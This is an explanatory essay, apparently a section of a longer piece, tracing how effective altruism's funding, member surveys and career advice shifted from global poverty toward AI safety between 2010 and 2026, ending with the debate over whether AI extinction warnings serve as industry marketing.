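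His other activities that winter had little to do with extinction. Five days after the first post, he answered donors' questions in *Responses to questions on donating to 80k, GWWC, EAA and LYCS*. None of the four organisations, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can, Effective Animal Activism and The Life You Can Save, worked on AI. At the start of December he was criticising GiveWell's choice of GiveDirectly, in a dispute about which poverty charity was better. A year later, in *Where I'm giving and why*, he favoured donations to the Centre for Effective Altruism, partly because he expected evidence about the best uses of money to improve greatly within a few years. He seems not to have settled on a cause, although someone who had settled on one with few supporters might also have chosen to fund the movement's growth.

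### Beckstead's dissertation

Of all the founders, Beckstead left the clearest record of putting the far future first. He helped start the first American chapter of Giving What We Can in 2010, and in June of that year he commented on a GiveWell blog post about the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. In 2011 he won an essay contest at the Future of Humanity Institute with an extract from his doctoral work. Its title, "Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk", suggests that he already saw extinction as competing with other causes for priority.

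The main claim of Beckstead's 2013 philosophy dissertation at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, is that what matters most, in expectation, is the general path our descendants follow over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. Like Bostrom, he reasoned from the enormous number of people who might yet live. Much of the thesis defends the premise that their lives count as much as ours, against philosophers who think that people who don't yet exist, and may never exist, give us weaker reasons to act, or none.

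The conclusion applies to extinction, but also to smaller changes that persist. Beckstead suggested that it might therefore be substantially more important to save a life in a rich country than in a poor one, other things being equal, because richer countries have more innovation and more productive workers, so the effects spread further. This conflicts with the case for Giving What We Can, which depends on poor people's lives being much cheaper to save. The lower cost could still make saving lives in poor countries the better choice in practice, but someone who had reached this point no longer thought about poverty in the way the group's leaflets presented it.

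Beckstead's dissertation is a work of moral philosophy, and its case doesn't rest on a forecast about AI. Effective altruists now treat it as a founding text of longtermism, but he wrote it for examiners and other philosophers, and few people who had pledged to fight malaria would have come across it. In 2013 he published a short essay for effective altruists, "Preventing Human Extinction", with Matt Wage and Singer, the philosopher most closely identified with the duty to help the poor. The *EA Handbook*, a later collection for newcomers, includes the essay.

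### How many founders, and afraid of what

Beckstead and Michelle Hutchinson set up the Centre for Effective Altruism with Ord and MacAskill in February 2012. These four, Holden Karnofsky, Elie Hassenfeld, Bernadette Young and Benjamin Todd were the eight founders of the main organisations. Karnofsky, Ord, MacAskill and Beckstead had written about existential risk or AI by the end of 2012. Gleiberman also cites a 2013 post by Todd. None of these documents records what Hassenfeld, Young or Hutchinson thought.

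The four did not agree. Karnofsky had just advised donors against giving to the Singularity Institute. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) shows that in October 2013 he and Dario Amodei were still asking the institute's leaders what they were working on and why. Ord had discussed extinction for years and worked at an institute devoted to humanity's future, but the organisation he ran focused on helping the poor. MacAskill found the arguments powerful but had not committed himself. Only Beckstead had argued at length that the far future should outweigh everything else. He was the newest to the subject of the three in Oxford's circle, and Ord had been discussing it with Bostrom for years before he took it up.

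The Oxford founders wrote mostly about existential risk or the far future in general. Before 2013, it was mainly Yudkowsky, Shulman and their colleagues who singled out AI. They supplied the movement with arguments and some of its staff but did not found its charities. Rob Wiblin, who belonged to the same wider group, had blogged about Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's ideas since 2009 and became executive director of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2013. Even the founders who feared extinction early on had not yet chosen AI, since that fear could also have led them to work on pandemics or nuclear war.

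## How much money went to AI and to other causes

Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, but for about ten years it spent much more on global health. In 2025 it spent more on AI than on health, probably for the first time. Across all effective altruist funders, health still received nearly twice as much as AI that year, mostly because GiveWell raises money from tens of thousands of other donors and directs all of it to health.

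### Coefficient Giving's grants

AI safety had very little money before 2015. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, covers everyone who uses private philanthropy to reduce extreme risks from AI, whether or not they are effective altruists. It treats 2015 as the turning point because Elon Musk gave $10 million that year to the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit. It also counts $1 billion from Musk and others to found OpenAI, though the backers had only promised that sum. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) soon became the field's main funder and had granted $330 million by 2023.

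Longterm Wiki's page *Coefficient Giving* repeats a different count, taken from LessWrong, of $336 million for AI safety from 2017 to 2024, or 12% of the $2.8 billion the funder gave in those years. The two totals are almost equal although one covers an extra year, so they must be based on different definitions of the category. Each is about a third of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving said it had given to GiveWell's recommendations alone by December 2025.

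For the early years, these running totals are more informative than annual ones because a few large grants dominated. A $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 makes up 9% of the $336 million. Other grants were much smaller. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the programme that became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, got its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project with no permanent full-time staff.

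| Period | AI | Global health | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2024 | $336 million (12%) | over $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations (by December 2025) | $2.8 billion |
| 2024 | $168 million (26%) | about $260 million (40%) | about $650 million |
| 2025 | about $400 million (40%) | about $350 million (35%) | about $1 billion |
| 2026, expected | about $1 billion | at least $1 billion | not known |

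The annual totals and health shares for 2024 and 2025 come from Giving What We Can, which surveys more than 70 organisations that raise or direct money according to effective altruist principles. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, calls the split by cause "a rough look". The dollar amounts for health are his percentages multiplied by the annual totals.

The AI figures are harder to compare from year to year. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the $168 million figure for technical research, security and "fieldbuilding", which means training people and starting organisations. It doesn't mention grants for AI policy. The $400 million comes from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, whose compiler added up public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds and did not know how much the funder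 had given privately. The best like-for-like comparison covers only the budget for technical AI safety research, which more than tripled from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

Many published figures are for "global catastrophic risks", a category that also includes pandemics. According to Moore, half of Coefficient Giving's 2025 money, or about $500 million, went to this category. Coefficient Giving expected to spend more than $100 million on biological threats in 2026, according to its *Request for proposals biosecurity*. If it spent a similar amount on them in 2025, about $400 million would remain for AI, which is consistent with the bulletin.

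Catastrophic risks appear to have risen from about 20% of Coefficient Giving's money in 2024 to about 50% in 2025, but part of the increase comes from a change in categories. For 2024, Moore and Hoeijmakers (2025), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)*, put a further 20% under "meta charities", which raise money or recruit people for other charities. Moore's breakdown for 2025 has no such category. Twenty per cent of the 2024 total of $650 million is $130 million, less than Coefficient Giving committed to AI alone that year, so some of the AI money must have been counted under "meta charities". The true share for catastrophic risks in 2024 was therefore somewhere between 20% and 40%.

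The public grants database also has gaps. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* warned that the database generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures (Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation). Those donors supplied about 15% of the total in 2024 and more than $200 million in 2025. Grants can also take months to appear. In *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, a forum member named Jacco at first concluded that effective altruist funding had been falling since 2022 and that AI was displacing health. Other members supplied fuller figures, and one noted that the database might be missing half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks. Jacco added the new data and withdrew the claim that the total was falling.

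One reader of Jacco's data calculated that grants for global health fell by 9% between 2022 and 2024, and grants for long-term causes by 13%. These figures give little support to the forum chart that dated "EA 2.0" to 2022. Health received 54% of all effective altruist funding in 2022 by one count, and about 50% in both 2024 and 2025 by Giving What We Can's count. The mix of spending within long-term causes did change. Jacco found that Open Philanthropy was spending more on AI than it had over the previous five years or so, and about the same on other long-term causes.

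### GiveWell's totals

GiveWell raised $355 million in 2023 and $415 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy contributed $100 million and $108 million of those totals, respectively (Rasool, 2025, *GiveWell fundraising up 17% in 2024, driven overwhelmingly by returning donors*). Adding the two organisations' figures together counts this money twice unless it is subtracted once.

GiveWell raised $616 million in the year to January 2026, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. Moore puts the total without Coefficient Giving's money at about $490 million. That is about 60% more than the $307 million that donors other than Coefficient Giving gave the year before, by GiveWell's accounts, though Moore describes it as a doubling. Some donors may have been responding to the cuts governments were making to foreign aid at the time, but Moore is unsure how much the cuts contributed.

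GiveWell does not spend all its money in the year it receives it. It directed $397 million to programmes in 2024 and $427 million in 2025, when it took in $189 million more than it directed. By its own count, it has directed more than $3.5 billion since it started (GiveWell 2019, last updated October 2026).

The totals for 2026 will be much larger. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations, and in July 2026 it raised the sum to $1 billion. GiveWell expects its 2026 grants to approach or exceed $1 billion (*Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026).

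Coefficient Giving cited two reasons for the increase that bear on AI. It expects much more money for global health in the coming years, from Good Ventures and others, and would rather fill the cheapest gaps now than wait until many funders are competing to fill them. It also thinks that if people manage very powerful AI safely, the world could become so much richer that poor countries would need less charity later. That belief gives a funder reason to spend its health budget sooner, so in this case concern with AI led to more money for vaccines and bed nets.

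### The FTX Future Fund and smaller funders of AI safety

For a few months in 2022, a second very large funder seemed likely to shift the movement's giving towards long-term causes. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, which Nick Beckstead ran, opened that February. It planned to give away at least $100 million within the year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, for work on AI, pandemics and other threats to humanity's future. By September it had announced about $160 million in grants and investments, a quarter of what Open Philanthropy gave that year. In November Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. The fund's staff resigned and warned grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Some organisations later returned money for the exchange's creditors, so the announced total overstates what the fund contributed.

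No other funder came close to replacing it for some time. By the bulletin's estimates for 2025, $60 million came from Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors; $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes the money of the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn; and $30 million from Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit. Together, these funders and several smaller ones provided roughly $150 million. Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three-quarters of the AI safety money that the bulletin lists.

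That dependence may be easing. The bulletin forecasts $350 million from Longview in 2026 and $100 million from Macroscopic. The Longview figure is an extrapolation that doubles the growth in Longview's reported grants up to June. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may add $250 million, though it isn't an effective altruist organisation.

### Whether health gets "much more money than AI"

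Zachary Robinson said in the AFP report on eNCA that health has long received much more money than AI. Whether he was right depends heavily on whose money we count. The table starts with Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants and adds one funding source at a time.

| Money counted | Health | AI | Health dollars per AI dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving alone | $350 million | $400 million | 0.9 |
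| plus GiveWell's other donors | $840 million | $400 million | 2.1 |
| plus other effective altruist and AI safety funders | $1.04 billion | $550 million | 1.9 |
| plus US government health aid | $16 billion | $550 million | 29 |
| plus one sale of AI company shares | $16 billion | $82 billion | 0.2 |

The third row is the fairest test of Robinson's claim and supports it, although "much more" slightly overstates the difference in 2025. The row also counts money that GiveWell had received but not yet spent. Using the amount GiveWell directed in 2025 instead would lower the ratio to about 1.5.

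His statement fits the earlier years better. In 2024 these organisations together gave about $600 million to health and between $240 million and $360 million to catastrophic risks, including pandemics. The range depends on how much of the "meta" money is counted towards catastrophic risks. By 2025, however, the claim was no longer true of Coefficient Giving, the largest funder.

Government money makes the comparison lopsided. The US was spending about $15 billion a year on global health before it froze much of its foreign aid in January 2025. GiveWell's researchers forecast that half of this might disappear, which would bring the ratio down to about 16. The row also omits government spending on AI safety. Still, the ratio helps explain why an effective altruist who cares equally about both problems might choose AI safety, which is much more neglected.

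The last row adds the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. This shouldn't count as money for reducing AI risk, because investors were buying a stake in a business and most of their money will go towards building AI. Critics who say that "AI" gets far more than the poor may have sums like this in mind. Investments in AI companies can even end up funding help for the poor. Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026 that any equity from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies would go directly to the Against Malaria Foundation.

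The totals also depend on which organisations are counted. When a reader asked whether the Gates Foundation belonged in Giving What We Can's totals, Moore answered that he didn't know enough about how much of its grantmaking was "high-impact". Including such a large health funder would strengthen Robinson's case considerably, but the case would no longer be about effective altruists.

Health's lead could shrink or disappear in 2026. The effective altruist funders in the bulletin expect to give about $1.5 billion for AI safety, two-thirds of it from Coefficient Giving. GiveWell would take in about the same amount if its other donors gave as much as in 2025. Health will also get money from the rest of Coefficient Giving's programme, including a $165 million fund to help poorer countries cope with aid cuts, so it may stay slightly ahead. These figures are forecasts. The chief executive warned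 in a letter in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because some teams would be putting their time into starting new organisations that could use more money later.

### Expected giving from Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and they began trading the next day. The company, its staff and its founders have all set aside or promised stock for charity. The amounts are far larger than anything effective altruists have given so far, but Canelakes (2026) explains in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that very little of the money can move yet.

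- The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. It has not said when the fund will start giving.
- About half the staff take part in a donation programme. By an estimate from the news site TechCrunch, they have pledged stock worth $23 billion, and the company's matching contributions would add $53 billion. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer employees pledge. Most staff can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.
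- The seven founders have pledged 80% of their own stock, worth $112 billion at $83 a share. Anthropic's filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares, and they haven't settled who will receive the money.

All of these values change with the share price. Less than a month before the sale, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the same founders' pledge at about $30 billion less.

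Anthropic itself has given little by comparison. It promised $50 million to a fund for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 has gone to a food bank, a winter shelter and other local charities. It has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI. It also gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but that is political spending. None of these sums went to global health.

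The staff money is the most likely to change the proportions soon. At the share price of 23 November, the staff pledges and the company's match were worth about $70 billion. Spread over ten years, that is $7 billion a year, more than three times what all the organisations in Giving What We Can's survey moved in 2025. Suppose the staff gave 40% to health and 20% to AI safety, roughly the split between health and catastrophic risks among the smaller organisations in that survey. Health would get $2.8 billion a year from them and AI $1.4 billion. Added to the 2025 totals, this would leave health with about twice as much as AI, much as now. If the staff reversed those shares, AI would get about $3.4 billion a year in total and health $2.4 billion.

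Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, or how much money will go to neither cause. Moore reports that some of the newly rich have given to GiveWell for years, while others are working with Coefficient Giving on animal welfare, pandemics or AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took Giving What We Can's 10% pledge as a student. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) fears that much of the money will be given according to effective altruist thinking, but one of the examples he criticises is a 2010 post in which Amodei was deciding between a tuberculosis charity and a vaccine charity. Peter Singer told Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, that the new wealth was a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to act on extreme poverty.

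Health charities may also be able to use a windfall faster. Coefficient Giving finds that delivering vaccines or nets is easier to expand than research or advocacy. AI safety groups hire from a small pool of specialists, some of whom could earn millions of dollars a year at the AI companies. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for GiveWell in 2026 is partly a bet that new donors will keep the expanded health programmes going, and it warns that their money may never come.

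## What members ranked first and what careers they were advised to take

The best evidence of what ordinary effective altruists consider most important is the EA Survey, which volunteers started in 2014 and the research group Rethink Priorities later took over. Coefficient Giving's grants show little about this because most of its money comes from one couple. Poverty ranked far ahead of AI in the early surveys. The two were about level by 2022, and in 2024 slightly more respondents put AI first than poverty. Among the most involved members, AI had passed poverty by 2022 at the latest.

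### Ten years of the EA Survey

In May 2014, *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* asked people which causes on a list they supported, with no limit on the number. Of the 813 respondents who counted themselves as members, 579 supported work on poverty, 332 on AI risk and 296 on animals. The analysts called poverty "a clear leader", but one reader thought the sample was roughly evenly split, since the largest cause had less than twice the support of the smallest. The AI figure is probably too high, because the organisers shared the survey on LessWrong but not on the websites of GiveWell, Giving What We Can or 80,000 Hours. Even so, AI already had a sizeable following. Donations leaned further towards poverty, with 211 respondents having given to the Against Malaria Foundation and 77 to MIRI.

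Since 2015, respondents have rated each cause on a five-step scale: no resources, some resources, significant resources, near-top priority and top priority. Respondents are encouraged to choose one top priority but can choose several. In 2019, about one in six of those who chose a top priority chose more than one.

The table combines the 2014 results with figures from .impact's *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, McCormick's report on the 2017 wave, Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, and Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (2025).

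| Wave | Sample | Answer counted | Poverty | AI risk | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 813 | supports the cause | 71% | 41% | 36% |
| 2015 | 2,352 | top priority | 37% | at most 9% | at most 9% |
| 2017 | about 1,470 | top priority | 41% | 16% | at most 16% |
| 2019 | about 2,030 | top or near-top | 62% | 44% to 49% | 34% to 49% |
| 2024 | about 1,850 | top or near-top | 70% | 70% | 55% |
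| 2024 | about 1,850 | top priority | 35% for AI, 30% for poverty | see left | 21% |

In 2024, 35% of respondents rated AI a top priority and 30% rated poverty one, but the two causes' average ratings were still tied. AI caught up mainly by gaining support. Poverty's average rating fell steadily from 2015 to 2020, according to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, but the share of respondents giving it one of the two highest ratings was no lower in 2024 than in 2019. Opposition to AI work had faded early. McCormick found that about 6% of respondents in 2017 wanted no resources to go to AI, down from about 16% in the earlier surveys.

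Poverty, AI and biosecurity were already nearly tied in 2022, when about 3,000 people answered the survey. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, calculated how often a respondent would rate one of these causes above another, and every pairing came out close to 50-50.

AI and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have risen since 2022, and in 2024 animal welfare was among the highest-rated causes for the first time. Ratings for climate change and mental health have fallen since 2020. Ratings for nuclear security and other existential risks have also fallen over that period, so members have not simply become more interested in preventing extinction in general.

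A spread of longtermism doesn't explain AI's rise either. In 2022, 46% of respondents agreed that effects on the very long-term future matter most when doing good, and 37% disagreed. By 2024, agreement had fallen slightly while AI's rating had risen. A commenter on the 2024 results suggested that many people now expect danger from AI within ten years and don't need to invoke future generations to justify their concern. That fits the trend, though respondents who rate AI highly are still more likely to accept longtermism and want a larger share of the movement's resources to go to long-term causes.

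How the organisers group the causes also affects which one ranks first. A reader of the 2017 results objected that the organisers had split concern for the long-term future into several options, while "poverty" covered health, education and economic development together. Combining the long-term options wouldn't have changed the result that year, since 237 people put AI first and 150 put other long-term risks first, against 601 for poverty. Grouping did change the result in 2019, when Rethink Priorities asked respondents to pick just one of five broad areas and 41% picked "Long Term Future / Catastrophic and Existential Risk Reduction", more than picked poverty. But 46% of the people who had put climate change first also picked that area, so the 41% doesn't measure how many people were worried about AI.

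### Newcomers and the most involved

The narrowing gap could mean that members changed their minds or that different people joined. Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA priorities changed over time*, matched the responses of 184 people who had answered in both 2015 and 2017. Of these, 36 raised AI into their top or near-top priorities and 7 dropped it, while 9 raised poverty and 17 dropped it. The net shift away from poverty is larger if we count only first place, since 35 people stopped ranking it first and 11 started.

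Newcomers did not lead the change. In the 2017 wave, people who had learned of effective altruism in 2013 or earlier were about evenly divided on whether AI deserved a top or near-top rating, while later arrivals were less favourable to AI and much keener on poverty as a cause. Hurford and Barnett were cautious about interpreting this difference, because in 2015 newcomers had been less keen on poverty than veterans. Some of the difference may reflect who joined in which year.

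The 2019 results are stronger evidence that existing members changed their priorities. Of 1,944 people who answered, 42% said they had favoured a different cause when they first got involved. Among those who had switched, most had started with poverty and just over half now chose the long-term future.

Members' priorities have differed most by how involved they are in the movement. In 2022, highly engaged members rated AI above every other cause on average, and 47% of them gave their highest rating only to a long-term cause, while 13% gave it only to a near-term one such as poverty. Among less engaged members, 26% gave it only to a long-term cause and 31% only to a near-term one. In 2024, highly engaged members wanted 39% of the movement's resources to go to long-term causes and 30% to people alive today. Less engaged members wanted 30% to go to long-term causes and 46% to people alive today.

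The engagement scale partly measures closeness to the movement's institutions, so highly engaged respondents have not necessarily thought hardest about priorities. Its examples of considerable engagement include attending a conference or applying for career coaching, and an example of high engagement is working for an effective altruist organisation. Someone who gives half their salary to malaria charities but does none of these things might choose a lower level. A commenter on the 2022 results made this objection, adding that organisers had historically not invited advocates of global health to leaders' meetings, and that people then cited the attendees' preferences against global health. The split is still evidence of what the movement's staff and organisers believe, but it is poor evidence of the views of its most committed donors.

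In 2017, 63% of respondents in the San Francisco Bay Area rated AI a top or near-top priority, compared with 45% of those elsewhere.

### Who answers the survey

Effective altruism has no membership roll to sample from, so the organisers post the survey where they expect to find members, and people choose whether to answer. In its report on the 2015 wave, .impact warned that respondents were "not likely to be representative". Rethink Priorities estimated that the community had between 4,700 and 10,000 people in 2019. If so, that year's 2,513 respondents were roughly a quarter to a half of it, which is unusually good coverage for a survey of this kind. The people who did not respond may still differ from the respondents.

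Departures alone could also produce a trend. Suppose 3,000 people answer one survey and 30% of them put AI first. Two years later, 72% of those who put AI first answer again, but only 57% of everyone else does. AI's share rises to 35% even though nobody has changed their mind. Between 2022 and 2024, after FTX collapsed, the number of respondents fell by more than a third, so departures may explain the most recent rise. They can't explain the shift among the 184 people whom Hurford and Barnett followed, though that group included only people who stayed.

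The survey questions also changed. The yes-or-no answers from 2014 can't be compared with later ratings, and in 2018 the organisers replaced a single option for long-term risks other than AI with several narrower ones. There was no survey in 2016. The wording for poverty, AI and animals stayed much the same from 2015, so the broad trend for those three is fairly reliable, but small differences between consecutive surveys are not.

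### From earning to give to artificial general intelligence

80,000 Hours first became known for recommending "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. In the 2014 survey, 214 of the 628 members who named a career path were aiming to do this, compared with 166 aiming for research and 91 for nonprofit work. Many of those planning to earn to give had barely begun, and the median donation in 2013 among those who weren't students was $1,845. By 2015 William MacAskill was writing that 80,000 Hours thought only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long term.

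In 2016, AI reached the top of 80,000 Hours' list of pressing problems, but the organisation continued to research other careers and interview people about other subjects. Then, on 20 March 2025, Bowerman (2025) announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would focus its new effort on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task about as well as a person.

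80,000 Hours (2025) gave three reasons. Its staff thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. Governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms that would govern it, so people could still influence them. And 80,000 Hours was well placed to help more people do that.

The existing articles would stay online, but readers should not expect new ones on subjects unrelated to AGI. The job board would still list other roles but set a higher bar for including them, and staff would do little or no research into careers in other causes. They would judge possible work by how much it helped AI go better, which could still include work on subjects such as engineered pandemics that AI could make worse. They still did not think everyone trying to do the most good should work on AI.

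A member called Rocky wrote the most detailed objection to 80,000 Hours' new direction. Rocky found the direction valuable but wanted it pursued under a separate name, because 80,000 Hours had built up trust and search rankings over thirteen years and become one of the main ways people interested in any cause entered the movement. Rocky thought smaller projects could not replace it quickly. Rocky also argued that short timelines make other work more urgent, because if transformative AI is five years away, specialists in nuclear risk need to be doing their best work now, whether or not they believe the forecast.

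A staff member replied that they had considered a separate site and might still create one, but that the harder question was what to do with the existing site, which did not convey how urgent they thought the problem was. They also said the change was less of a break than Rocky supposed, because 80,000 Hours had ranked AI first for years. This answers the charge that the organisation changed its priorities suddenly, but it is less help to a student interested in global health, who can no longer expect new research from the organisation.

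Other members worried about how the decision was made and about getting stuck with the new focus. *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, written by a newcomer, said the change might be justified but expressed concern about how little say the community had had. Untanglerfish asked for a promise to return to a broad focus if, for example, investment in AI fell below a stated sum or models failed a stated test by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said it would identify signs that the strategy was failing, but its announcement included no such thresholds. Untanglerfish's proposal is good because an organisation that recruits staff for one problem will find it harder to notice that the problem has shrunk.

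In its version for the general public, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours answers the question of whether its values had changed with "No — not at all." The staff describe their values there as "deeply informed by" the principles of effective altruism, whereas on the movement's own forum they had simply called them EA values.

### Whether AI safety still needs effective altruism

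Matt Reardon argued in his essay "The Soul of EA is in Trouble" that the 80,000 Hours decision was the clearest sign of a wider trend. People who once called themselves effective altruists, he wrote, now say only that they work on AI safety, as though the movement had pointed them to the right problem and they no longer needed it. He accepted that dropping the label is often sensible, because association with a niche moral movement makes it harder to build political alliances, but he feared that people would lose sight of the movement's goal as well.

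In Reardon's account, an organisation plays down its real aim to attract talented staff and respectable partners, intending to return to it once it has influence. But the new staff never shared that aim, and the old staff get used to working without it. Reardon reported meeting people who had finished an introductory AI safety course and seemed unaware that anyone worried about extinction. He also described a retreat of about 25 people where only three or four were vegetarian or vegan, though he would have expected about 70%. He labelled that story as fictionalised, and 70% would have been high for the movement as a whole, since 33% of survey respondents in 2014 were vegetarian or vegan. The survey's rising ratings for animal welfare are also evidence against his account, at least for people who still call themselves effective altruists.

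Koehler replied on behalf of 80,000 Hours that people and organisations have always had to aim at some intermediate outcome on the way to doing good. GiveWell does this when it counts deaths averted. The reply is correct but doesn't fully answer Reardon, who argued that someone has to keep checking whether the intermediate outcome still serves the final one, and doubted that anyone in AI safety had much incentive to do so.

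In October 2025 MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, argued with two groups at once. Some people, many of them in AI safety, thought effective altruism was a "legacy movement" that could now fade away. Others wanted it to return to global health, animals and effective giving. MacAskill wanted it to take on the whole transition to a world with AGI, including problems that AI safety researchers mostly leave alone:

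- whether AI systems could have welfare or deserve rights
- how to stop a small group from using AI to seize power
- what character AI systems should have, and how they might distort public debate
- who should govern activity in space

He suggested that about 15% of effective altruists should work mainly on such newer causes for now, rising to 30% or more, while others continued to work on health, animals, biosecurity and AI safety. His main reason was that the newer causes were neglected. He estimated that a technical safety researcher could start on about $1 million a year, including shares. Several fellowships trained people for those jobs, but almost nothing led people into the newer fields. He admitted that this neglect was also a weakness, because those fields still lacked the organisations to employ many recruits.

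MacAskill also thought that AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruist groups at universities, probably more than was wise. A typical member is about 20 and needs three years before contributing much to AI safety, so a student recruited in 2025 would start in 2028. If AGI came soon, that would leave little time, while the newer causes would still matter afterwards.

A commenter, Nick, objected that MacAskill was judging a movement for doing good by how many new ideas it produced. Nick listed practical successes, including GiveWell's fundraising and progress against factory farming, and warned against pulling people away from fields where they had spent years building skill. MacAskill answered that effective altruists ask whether they are doing the *most* good, and that movements lose much of their effect when they stop revising their priorities. Both can be right about different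 people, because a student can change course more easily than someone who has spent ten years running a malaria programme.

In the essay, MacAskill, a founder of the movement, had the impression that people handling its communications wanted "to downplay or shy away from the AI focus". He thought this was a mistake and blamed a preoccupation with the brand since the collapse of FTX. His remark bears on the older dispute about candour, and it came nine years after 80,000 Hours had publicly ranked AI first.

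The Centre for Effective Altruism's policy is to stay open to all causes. Under this "principles-first" approach, it promotes impartial comparison of causes and lets people reach their own conclusions, instead of recruiting for AI safety directly. The argument for this is that the present ranking may be wrong or become outdated, and a group recruited for one cause would be badly placed to find the next. A supplementary survey of about 600 members in the winter of 2023 to 2024 gives the policy some support. Most respondents said the movement's ideas had attracted them more than its specific causes. But nearly a third thought they would probably not have joined if it had neglected the cause they cared about most, so a movement devoted to AI alone might lose many future members. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reported that 25% more people had engaged with the centre's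 programmes in 2025.

MacAskill agreed with the policy but suspected that some people used it as an excuse to keep the same list of causes. He argued that being open to every cause is compatible with putting most effort into one. His example was Y Combinator, which will invest in new companies in any industry. He said that around 90% of its recent companies work on AI because it expects the most revenue there.

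### Advice moved before most members did

The careers adviser 80,000 Hours ranked AI first in 2016. A year later only 16% of survey respondents did, although two-fifths of respondents had supported work on AI in 2014. Members did not rank AI as highly as poverty until about 2022, roughly six years after 80,000 Hours ranked it first. Coefficient Giving's grants favoured health until 2025, nine years after that ranking.

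It is harder to establish whether the advice caused the later shift. In 2019, people who had received coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar respondents to choose the long-term future. Persuasion probably explains some of that difference, but people already interested in AI also had more reason to ask for coaching. The difference was larger for LessWrong members, at 20 points. Rapid progress in AI throughout these years may also have contributed to the shift.

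Members' priorities and the career advice they received shifted towards AI before some of them began to identify with AI safety instead of effective altruism. In June 2022 Claire Zabel was already urging people who recruited for work on existential risk to talk more about the risk and less about effective altruism. MacAskill thinks the collapse of FTX and the surge of interest in AI then pushed this shift in emphasis much too far. The EA Survey can't measure the change in identity, because someone who now identifies only with AI safety has little reason to fill it in. If many such people have stopped responding, recent surveys understate how far people who have been involved in effective altruism have moved towards AI.

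## Whether the warnings began as a way to sell AI

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing on X that the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger backed him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Soon afterwards Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Many commentators suspected that AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. If the fear began as a sales pitch, effective altruists got it from the AI industry, and the change, concealment and continuity views are all wrong about its source.

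### Advertising, distraction and regulatory capture

One version of this suspicion is that the warnings work as advertising, because anyone who says a product could end the world is also telling buyers that it is extremely powerful. An opinion piece in Undark says that "Doomsaying is great marketing" and argues that it makes businesses and schools worry about being left behind if they don't use AI. *The psychology of AI doom*, a letter in the deeplearning.ai newsletter, adds that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed danger to interest investors, and that spreading fear is an easy way to get attention.

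A second version treats the warnings as a distraction from harm that AI is already doing. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953, executives of several American cigarette companies met because they worried that scientific findings might lead the government to curb smoking. They decided to ask for more research instead of attacking the findings directly. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies protect themselves differently, by filling the debate with future risks. The Nation made a similar complaint in 2023, after more than 350 executives, engineers and researchers signed a sentence ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The magazine compared the threat to Saddam Hussein's mythical weapons and pointed to immediate risks such as discrimination.

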